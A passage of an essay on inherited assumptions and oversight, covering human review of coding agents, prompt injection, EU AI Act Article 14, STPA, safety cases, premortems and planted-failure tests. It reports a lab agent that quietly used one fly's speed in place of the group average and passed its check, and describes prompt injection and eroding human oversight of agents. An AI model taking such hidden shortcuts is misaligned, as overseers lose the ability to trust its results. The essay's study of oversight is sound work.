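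The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total to 943. In Skitka's experiment, too, human supervision added almost nothing to the average score. But auto mode checks for dangerous actions, and a function that ignores refunds is not dangerous in that sense, so somebody still has to find out whether the code is right.

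People do not approve everything so readily, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many may have changed their minds about what they want, but they are evidently reading the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. That may be a sensible way to divide attention, but it does not catch silent defects, because they do not look unusual.

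### Is deviance becoming normal?

Some security specialists describe a slower process using Vaughan's term, the normalization of deviance. In a December 2025 essay, quoted by Willison (2025) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although they know it is not. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies take the lack of a successful attack as proof that they are secure, then relax their precautions or stop having people check.

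In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compared people who approve agents' actions to hospital nurses, who answer every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that people asked to approve one action after another do a good job at first, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

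Brandwine's example is closer to automation complacency than to what happened at NASA. NASA's engineers repeatedly wrote down why the damage was acceptable, whereas a nurse who stops answering alarms has not persuaded the hospital that alarms are unnecessary. Rehberger's argument is closer to Vaughan's because it concerns what organisations come to allow.

The best evidence for such a change may be in Claude Code's settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, and the share of users with one was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These rules relax the original precaution, but users may have learned from experience that approval requests were rarely useful, and the agents may have improved. Some users may never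 have accepted the original standard. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need records like those Vaughan had from NASA, showing what companies required people to check, when they changed the rules and what reasons they gave.

Brandwine's alternative is to make a person accountable for each agent without having that person approve each action. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so that logs identify both the agent and the employee it acted for. It also limits what each agent can do. Accountability gives employees a reason to set up their agents carefully, but it doesn't help anyone notice a defect.

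It may also put the blame in the wrong place. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) imagines a company where agents increase the amount of code and managers come to expect the faster pace. Developers review each change less thoroughly to keep up. When a fault gets through, people who do not do this work say the developer should have caught it. The scenario shows how a company could rely on careful review while making it impractical, but Allspaw made it up to illustrate a pattern, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

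### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use AI. They also warn that developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose output sounds more confident and is easier to skim, which would make the next reviewers' job harder. They present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

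One proposal is for developers to design agents around the reviewer's needs. For example, an agent could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see its recommendation, or present related changes together instead of interrupting for each one. Employers could have staff regularly do the work without AI and stop rewarding them for output alone. At important moments, the software could ask reviewers, "What assumption does this approval rest on?"

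That question is well suited to the most common failure in the programming experiment, where people did not consider what the supplied checks did not cover, but it may not work. Adding the word "Verify" to the messages in Skitka's experiment had no significant effect. A question that needs a specific answer might do better, but people could also learn to answer it without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that slow them down. They drew their proposals largely from research on other kinds of automation and have not tested them together on coding agents.

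One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. The programming experiment gives the objection mixed support. Frequent users of agents were no better at finding silent defects, so frequent use may not teach people to supervise agents. But participants improved after they saw which of their solutions had failed. In ordinary work, developers may not learn about a missed defect for months, if ever.

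A more basic problem is that people use agents to save themselves work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh support stronger oversight but concede that an agent loses much of its practical value if someone has to review every action. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, which few people would want to read just to check the names of two cities.

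Yet looking only at the answer can also mislead. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory testing agents on analyzing fruit fly videos. One agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging the speeds of each fly and then of the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. The answer was close to correct only because that fly happened to move at near the average speed. It passed the laboratory's check, and the researchers did not discover the shortcut until they looked at how the agent had worked.

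Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signs that matter for the task instead of everything the agent does. In another test, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite directions. A glance at the graph can therefore show that the agent has used the wrong data.

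The same graph can look normal when the labels are wrong. Python starts counting from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, starts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. Selective checks are a reasonable compromise, but each catches only certain errors, and someone has to know enough about the work to choose them. Passi and Singh therefore want developers of agents to provide records that people can follow, and organisations that use agents to give reviewers enough time, training and authority.

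How much review is worthwhile still depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Participants who found a defect typically spent an additional five minutes, though some of that time went on repairs. Few prototypes would justify the extra time, but it is very little for software that will bill thousands of customers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. It will not apply to most coding agents, but it relies on the same expectation that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirement, overseers must be able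 to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They must also remain alert to automation bias.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to high-risk AI built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

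Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, objected in 2022 that rules of this kind assume people can do the overseeing. Gaube and colleagues cite his work to argue that people may sometimes be unable to oversee a system effectively. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise policymakers for a related mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without asking how well the two will work together.

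The programming experiment illustrates Green's objection. Its participants could inspect, question and correct everything the agent produced, and they knew that the supplied checks were incomplete. They had most of the abilities that Article 14 requires and still left 61% of the silent defects in place. But they were not trained overseers of a high-risk system, and the advanced programmers did better. The results suggest that this kind of oversight is unreliable, but they do not show that it is impossible.

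Article 14 may still help if it makes companies design systems that people can understand and correct. Oversight is also possible without approving each output as it appears. Gaube and colleagues describe other people monitoring a system's results over days or weeks. An accountant who compared a month of customer balances with the refunds paid would probably notice the billing defect that a programmer had missed.

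The makers of a high-risk system could also measure how often its intended overseers notice wrong output under normal working conditions. Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly to an MCAS failure without testing how they would react to the full set of warnings. A company would be making a similar assumption if it gave an overseer a screen and an override button but never tested whether that person could tell when to press it.

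## Hazard analysis that writes assumptions down and tracks them

Engineers cannot test an assumption they have not noticed. Some methods of hazard analysis help them find a system's assumptions before the system causes harm, and a few also make somebody responsible for checking those assumptions later. Writing assumptions down is not enough on its own. AECL listed its assumptions about software in the Therac-25 hazard analysis, then calculated the risks as if those assumptions were true.

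### How STPA works

Older methods are used mainly to find parts that might fail. They include the fault tree, which AECL used, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the NTSB recommended after the Royal Majesty ran aground. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT to also find accidents in which every part works as specified.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the method, give the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started the software early to spread the processor's work more evenly, and it shut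 down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and each acts on its own picture of the thing it controls. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. The first assumption is that a well-designed system will never enter those states.
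2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what feedback they receive. If feedback is missing, the controller must be assuming something that it cannot observe.
3. They consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. To say when a command is dangerous, analysts have to state conditions that the designers may have taken for granted.
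4. They write scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect. A scenario often includes a false belief and the reason for it.

Operators appear in the diagram as controllers, so analysts have to ask what an operator would see and believe during a fault. Boeing did this only partly when it made assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS.

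### An infusion pump on a different ward

In an invented example, a hospital moves twelve infusion pumps from an adult ward to a children's ward. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse types in. For one drug, these pumps refuse any rate above 20 mg per hour. A pharmacist chose that limit years ago. The highest safe rate is 0.4 mg per hour for each kilogram of body weight, and the pharmacist assumed that every patient would weigh at least 50 kg:

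0.4 × 50 = 20 mg per hour

A nurse, an engineer and the hospital's current pharmacist analyse the move. In the first step, they record the loss as "the drug injures a patient". They initially describe the hazard as "the pump exceeds its limit", but the nurse objects that the limit has no effect on how a patient's body responds to the drug. They change it to "the patient receives the drug faster than is safe for that patient". This wording separates the limit from the safe rate, so the team has to ask whether they match.

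In the second step, they draw the control diagram, which contains the following information:

| Controller | Controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The prescribed rate | The patient's chart, including weight |
| Pharmacist | The limit stored in the pump | None once the limit is stored |
| Nurse | The rate typed into the pump | The pump's screen, and an hourly look at the patient |
| Pump | The flow of the drug | The amount pumped, but not the patient's weight |

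The two clearest gaps are that the pump cannot detect who is connected to it and that the pharmacist does not find out when a pump changes wards.

The third step concerns the pump's command to start the infusion. The pump might refuse a rate that the patient needs, accept one that is too high, start before the nurse has fitted the right syringe, or keep running after the full dose. The team concentrates on the second of these. To define "too high", they need the figure of 0.4 mg per kilogram, so they look up where the 20 mg limit came from and find the assumption about weight.

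The fourth step produces this scenario. A doctor prescribes 2.0 mg per hour for a child who weighs 10 kg. The nurse misses the decimal point and types 20. The pump accepts the rate and displays "within limits", which the nurse takes as confirmation. The highest safe rate for this child is

0.4 × 10 = 4 mg per hour

so the child receives five times that amount. The pump has met its specification throughout.

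The best repair would be a pump that calculates the limit from the patient's weight, although its safety would depend on someone entering the right weight. Until the hospital can buy such pumps, the team gives the children's ward pumps with suitable limits and writes an entry for the old ones:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Every patient on a pump with the 20 mg limit weighs at least 50 kg |
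| Signs that it is failing | Hospital records link such a pump to a patient under 50 kg, or the pump connects to the network from another ward |
| Who watches | The duty pharmacist, who receives an automatic message |
| What they do | Phone the ward at once, have a nurse check the rate against the patient's weight, and replace the pump |

The pump's location alone would be a poor sign of whether the assumption holds. A frail adult on the original ward might weigh 42 kg, and the highest safe rate for that patient is 16.8 mg per hour, so the assumption could have been false before anybody moved a pump.

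### Tracking assumptions while a system is in use

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes keeping such entries for all of a system's safety-critical assumptions. A leading indicator is a sign, observable before an accident, that a safety assumption no longer holds. Industry has mostly looked for general indicators that suit any plant, such as a maintenance backlog or a rise in small leaks. Leveson thinks decades of this work have achieved little, and that useful indicators must be specific to the system. Just before the loss of Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle, and none helped to predict the accident.

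*A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (Leveson, 2013) presents an earlier version of the argument. It rejects the common advice to be "mindful of weak signals" because staff always see many odd signals that do not lead to accidents, so they need to know what to look for.

Much of the programme's vocabulary comes from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly to help the US Army plan years ahead. RAND's planners call an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force major changes to the plan. They look for load-bearing assumptions that could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers, then decide how to protect the plan. Leveson writes of "safety-critical" assumptions instead, but adopts three of RAND's terms:

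- **Shaping actions** help to keep an assumption true. The hospital could program its pumps to work only on the ward they were set up for.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for the assumption to fail. The hospital could keep spare pumps with children's limits ready for use.
- **Signposts** are foreseeable changes that trigger a planned response. The opening of a new ward could require a review of every pump limit.

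Signposts cannot cover changes that nobody foresaw, so staff also have to check from time to time that the assumptions still hold.

Leveson illustrates the method with TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible midair collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that no aircraft would fly faster than 600 knots, so it must handle two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and would not exceed that level for 20 years. That time limit was written down, so anyone who maintained TCAS in 2010 could see that the traffic assumption was due for review.

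Other assumptions concerned people. If TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, pilots were supposed to follow TCAS, and airlines were supposed to train them to do so. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after such a conflict. The airline involved had not given that training for a long time, and apparently nobody had the job of checking. The control centre was also supposed to keep two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done so at night. Either lapse could have served as a leading indicator, though it is easier to identify them after a collision than to pick them out beforehand from everything an aviation authority might monitor.

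A warning also has to lead to action. Before toxic gas escaped from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, an audit had recorded most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them. The plant had also turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed an early warning. Leveson therefore wants managers to decide the response to each indicator in advance, when they have less reason to explain a warning away. She suggests that people outside the project may need to do the monitoring, which would have made it harder for NASA's booster manager to keep waiving his own launch constraint.

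There is still little evidence that the programme works. Leveson describes a trial by Ioannis Dokas and colleagues, who added a search for warning signs to STPA and applied it to a drinking-water plant. They identified 43 signs, only six of which the plant already used. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The method evidently identified signs that experienced people had missed and judged useful, but the trial did not test whether any of them would precede an accident.

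### Vulnerability instead of likelihood

No organisation can monitor every assumption, so it has to choose which ones to track. Engineers usually set priorities by multiplying the severity of an event by its estimated likelihood. Leveson instead makes a yes-or-no judgement about whether each assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Vulnerable assumptions go on the list in order of the severity of the possible harm.

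One reason is that likelihood estimates for new technology can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed that a certain failure of the 787's lithium-ion batteries would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. At the assumed rate, the expected number of failures in that time was

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If failures were independent, the chance of two or more was about

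0.0052² / 2 ≈ 0.000014

or 1 in 74,000. Boeing might have been extraordinarily unlucky, but the estimate was much more likely to be wrong.

Leveson also objects to the timing of these estimates, because engineers often rate a hazard's likelihood before working out what could cause it, and then stop considering it if the rating is low. People tend to judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen, so engineers can dismiss a hazard because nobody has looked for its causes. Asking how an assumption could fail makes people look for causes first. An assumption that remains on the list does not necessarily need expensive protection, but somebody has to review it again.

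Deciding what is plausible is itself a rough judgement of likelihood. Leveson would leave out a meteorite striking an aircraft, although it is physically possible. She accepts that plausibility stands in for likelihood here, and argues that a cruder question leaves less room for error. Her argument is convincing for deciding what to list, but less helpful for deciding how often to check, because the technician with the paint tins needed a failure rate to know whether inspecting each batch was worthwhile. Where an organisation has good records of how often something fails, it would be wasteful to ignore them.

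The list may also become long. An early version of the approach produced a list of 250 risks for one part of NASA's management, though most did not need continual monitoring. Leveson recorded the assumptions behind TCAS while helping to certify it and found the effort reasonable, but she calls this experience anecdotal.

### Assumptions behind 59 offshore incidents

Many installations are old and their designers left no list of assumptions, so analysts can also look for assumptions in past incidents. Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2003), in *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems*, studied 59 reports of offshore incidents from a database kept by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, along with four reports on major accidents. They started from the idea that people at work rarely solve a whole problem themselves, but rely on tools, procedures and earlier solutions that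 contain other people's thinking, which means assuming that those solutions suit the present job.

For each report, the researchers drew a diagram of causes, worked out how people had relied on others and asked what would have had to be true for this to be safe. They sorted the answers into about 30 types, including these:

| Implied assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| No signal means all is well | A radio channel failed unnoticed, and a crane operator did not hear three "stop" messages |
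| If a part fits either way round, both ways work | A fitter installed part of a blowout preventer, a device that seals an oil well, the wrong way round, and it failed when needed |
| Things that look alike do the same job | Workers cut a pipe because it resembled a drain |
| Two protections are safer than one | Staff cleared an area for X-ray work by searching it and making an announcement, and both failed, probably because each seemed less important than the other |

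The first of these also describes the Royal Majesty, whose officers heard no alarm and took their position to be right.

Busby and colleagues turned the types into a computer tool that prompts designers and operators to ask whether they are making the same assumptions. It links each type to real incidents, because people easily dismiss a failure they have never seen. Hardly anyone had used the tool when the paper was written, and some early users complained that its advice to designers was not detailed enough.

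The researchers inferred the assumptions from short reports written by other people, and some of their inferences may be wrong. They argued that an inference only has to be plausible to help people think about future failures. This is a fair defence of using the list as a set of prompts, but the number of incidents under each type of assumption is weak evidence of how often that type causes harm.

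### STPA compared with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the accident scenarios found by older methods, such as fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, and many more, for much less time and money. In HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a team goes through a design and considers how each part of the process could deviate from it. For details of the evaluations, their handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA's own workshops.

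Published comparisons are less favourable. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance. After two hours of training in a method, the students had up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software. The averages were as follows:

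| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA did best on the first two measures but was the slowest. It produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer, so these beginners spent slightly less time on each requirement. Each figure is an average of only three group reports.

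The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so the researchers seem to have combined the three lists and calculated how much each method contributed. The percentages would be the same even if every group had missed half of the requirements for a safe system. All such comparisons have this limit, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check the answers against.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Eight of the FMEA hazards did not appear in the STPA results, which is hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that STPA finds everything. Eleven of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA results, though one diagram gives nine, apparently because two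 STPA hazards each matched two from FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for faults in communication between parts.

That STPA analysis contained its own assumption. The analysts rated a missing collision warning as "negligible", reasoning that the automatic brakes would prevent a crash if everything else worked. They wrote this reasoning down, so a reader can question it, but STPA did not stop them from using one protection as a reason to dismiss the loss of another.

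*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) also found that STPA combined with a security version of the method could help analysts identify more hazards than a method based on failure modes, but could take longer.

*Digital I&C* (Thomas, 2018), a set of slides by the handbook's co-author, reports the most striking result in STPA's favour. A nuclear plant had experienced a problem with the turbine of an emergency cooling pump, although no component had failed. An STPA analysis identified the problem in a blind test. It listed 14 specific causes for a single unsafe command, including a late signal to the turbine's controller. This shows that STPA can find a real fault of a kind that older methods tend to miss. However, a long list is more likely to include the right answer, and engineers without hindsight would still have had to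 decide which causes to act on.

How much a method finds also depends on who uses it. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, tested a related method and found that individuals performed poorly but their combined results were much better. STPA probably has the same weakness, since the infusion pump team needed someone who could find out where the limit came from. None of these comparisons followed the systems into use, so they do not show whether STPA prevents accidents.

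### Safety cases and reasons for doubt

In some industries, an organisation must also persuade a regulator or customer with a safety case, a written argument that its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It contains claims, evidence for them and an explanation of why the evidence supports them. Writing one can expose an inherited assumption, because the author has to state why a test or past record applies to the present system.

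The danger is that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is. Some engineers therefore list reasons for doubting each claim, which they call defeaters. Suppose that the hospital claims its pumps cannot overdose a child, because tests showed that they refuse every rate above the limit. There are three kinds of reason to doubt this:

- The claim may be false. Another hospital may have reported an overdose from the same pump.
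- The evidence may be wrong. The tests may have used an older version of the software.
- The evidence may be right but fail to support the claim. The pumps may enforce their limit perfectly, but the limit may be for adults.

Inherited assumptions are usually of the last kind, and repeating the tests would not reveal them. The author has to answer each doubt or mark it as unresolved in the document, where readers can see it. The practice still depends on someone thinking of the right doubt and being willing to write it down.

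### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the British military patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all played a crucial part in the loss, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

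The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed the year before, after nearly four years and at a cost of more than £400,000. In his review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave wrote that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the main dangers. He blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, but also a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

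The safety case was supposed to establish whether the aircraft was safe, but the people who produced it assumed from the start that it was. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* calls the result a "documentary rather than analytical exercise". The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Aircraft with all three design flaws had existed only since 1989, so about half of those 30 years provided little evidence about the design being assessed. Someone who had written down "30 years of safe flight apply to the present aircraft" and then looked for reasons to doubt it could have started with the list of modifications.

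The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the passage, which says that the people preparing such a safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from the modification for in-flight refuelling, and that the operators would have dealt with them. Unlike Haddon-Cave, the people who prepared the actual safety case did not know where the fire would start, but earlier incidents had given them some reason to look there.

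The project also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but its involvement did not prevent the errors. An adviser can be independent of the manufacturer and still start with the same belief that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

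## Premortems, assumption checks and planted failures

An STPA analysis needs a detailed model of the system and people who know how to build one. Some methods take less work and need only a meeting or a deliberately planted fault. In premortems and key assumptions checks, people examine what the planners have taken for granted. Planted failures test whether the operator on duty catches a fault or false target. An organisation may need both kinds of method, because a good plan can still depend on operators who miss things, and even alert operators cannot notice a fault that leaves no sign.

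### How a premortem works

In a premortem, a team that is about to start a project supposes that the project has already failed and works out why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every possible reason for the failure, including reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
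4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, until the list includes them all.
5. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

If a manager asks what might go wrong, "nothing much" is an acceptable answer. If the manager instead asks the team to suppose that the project has failed and explain why, the team can no longer give that answer, and pointing out a flaw becomes part of the job instead of a sign of disloyalty.

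In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing new algorithms for military air-campaign planners. One member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. At least one person in the room had known that the plan relied on a false assumption about equipment.

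A premortem can only bring out knowledge that someone present already has. The staff of a Therac-25 clinic could have imagined an overdose without guessing that a one-byte counter sometimes made the software skip the turntable check.

### What the 30% figure measured

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Other writers often repeat the figure.

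Collins, in *The premortem*, compares this sentence with what the study measured. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the study does not support the word "correctly". Listing 13 reasons instead of 10 helps a team only if at least one of the extra three is true and important. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) describe the study more cautiously. They write that people looking back on an imagined failure tend to think of causes they miss when looking ahead. They expect this to reduce excessive optimism "in principle", but say it needs more research.

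Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the complete method in 2010. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five experimental conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After the students had thought of solutions, their confidence also recovered most in the premortem condition.

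Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. A premortem lowered their confidence more than did imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, working alone or in groups made no significant difference. But these students all had the same information. A real team, like the one with the laptops, has more to gain from a meeting because its members know different things.

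Lower confidence is an improvement only if the team had been overconfident in the plan, and neither experiment could establish that. A team could become less confident in a good plan, or worry about the wrong part of a bad one.

### Do premortems lead to better plans?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes, came closer to measuring whether premortems find real problems. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

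Senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested more effective changes. They were also better at finding rare, potentially catastrophic risks that the people on the real project had missed. The scenario came from a historical case, so the judges had a partial list of correct answers, which the experiments on confidence lacked. But the study covered one project and only about twenty teams.

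*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging results from three preregistered studies and a pilot (2,345 participants in total). Participants predicted basketball or football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Premortems again reduced confidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures on causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. People who did a premortem were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

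Looking for outside causes can help a team find inherited assumptions. The renovation that moved the clinic's thermostat was outside the caretaker's control, and so was the new gear that made Jackson's lift coast too far. But "bad luck" gives a team nothing to check, so a leader could ask what the plan assumes about each outside cause on the list.

Teams may also find a weakness and not fix it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that did premortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons they gave, but few of them simplified their designs.

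People who use premortems at work tend to like them. EFCOG, an association of contractors for the US Department of Energy, published a review of 39 premortems done over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It concluded that the technique had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. The review draws on real projects, but organisations that adopt a method are not neutral about it.

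Politics can make the exercise harder. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government the results may leak to the press or Congress, and participants may use the exercise to delay or weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. This probably made people more candid, but it also means that whoever takes over the plan will inherit its assumptions without a record of the doubts about them.

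### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a more direct method. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual that the US government published in 2009, describes the key assumptions check in roughly this way:

1. The analysts write down their current conclusion.
2. They list everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold, including premises that nobody has stated.
3. For each premise, they ask why they believe it and how confident they are.
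4. They ask what events or information would make it false.
5. They keep the premises on which the conclusion depends and decide which need more evidence.

The manual also suggests asking whether an assumption might once have been true but no longer is, a question aimed directly at inherited assumptions.

One of the manual's examples is the search for the sniper who killed people in the Washington area in October 2002. Many people assumed the killer was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The killers were two black men, one of them 17 years old, in a blue car. The older man had served in the army, so the assumption about military training was partly right. An investigator who had listed the assumptions separately could have seen how little evidence there was for the van and been slower to dismiss reports of other vehicles.

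The clinic's caretaker could use the same method. The caretaker concludes from the display's reading of 22 °C that the medicines are safe. This follows only if the thermostat measures correctly and the air around it is about as warm as the air at the shelves. The caretaker believes the second premise because the installer put the thermostat in the storeroom. That premise would become false if someone moved the thermostat, which the caretaker could check by looking at the storeroom wall.

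The hard part is thinking of the second premise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment in which Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers part of a fault tree with 12 causes of a problem. When the researchers removed six causes, the managers should have moved the probability of those six to "all other", but they moved very little of it. A list of assumptions may therefore look complete to the people who wrote it even if half are missing. An outsider or a new team member may be more likely to notice the gaps.

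### Do these techniques improve judgement?

The key assumptions check is one of several structured analytic techniques that intelligence agencies have taught for years. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce of RAND found that the agencies had made little systematic effort to learn whether the techniques improved their work.

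Researchers have since tested a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts who had just learned the technique and to others from the same intake who had not. Those who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, was much more effective, reducing the mean error by 61%.

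This is a reason not to assume that a structured procedure necessarily improves judgement, but it is only indirect evidence about the key assumptions check. The analysts were given all the information and had to weigh it correctly, whereas an assumptions check is supposed to find a premise that nobody has examined. To test it fairly, researchers could give teams a plan containing a known false assumption and count how many find it, as Gallop and colleagues did in part with the torpedo.

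### Planted weapons at airport X-ray machines

Airport security routinely uses planted failures. Checkpoint screeners look at X-ray images of bags, nearly all of which are harmless. Threat image projection software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports a threat or passes the bag, the software displays a message revealing the test and whether they caught the planted item, and records the result.

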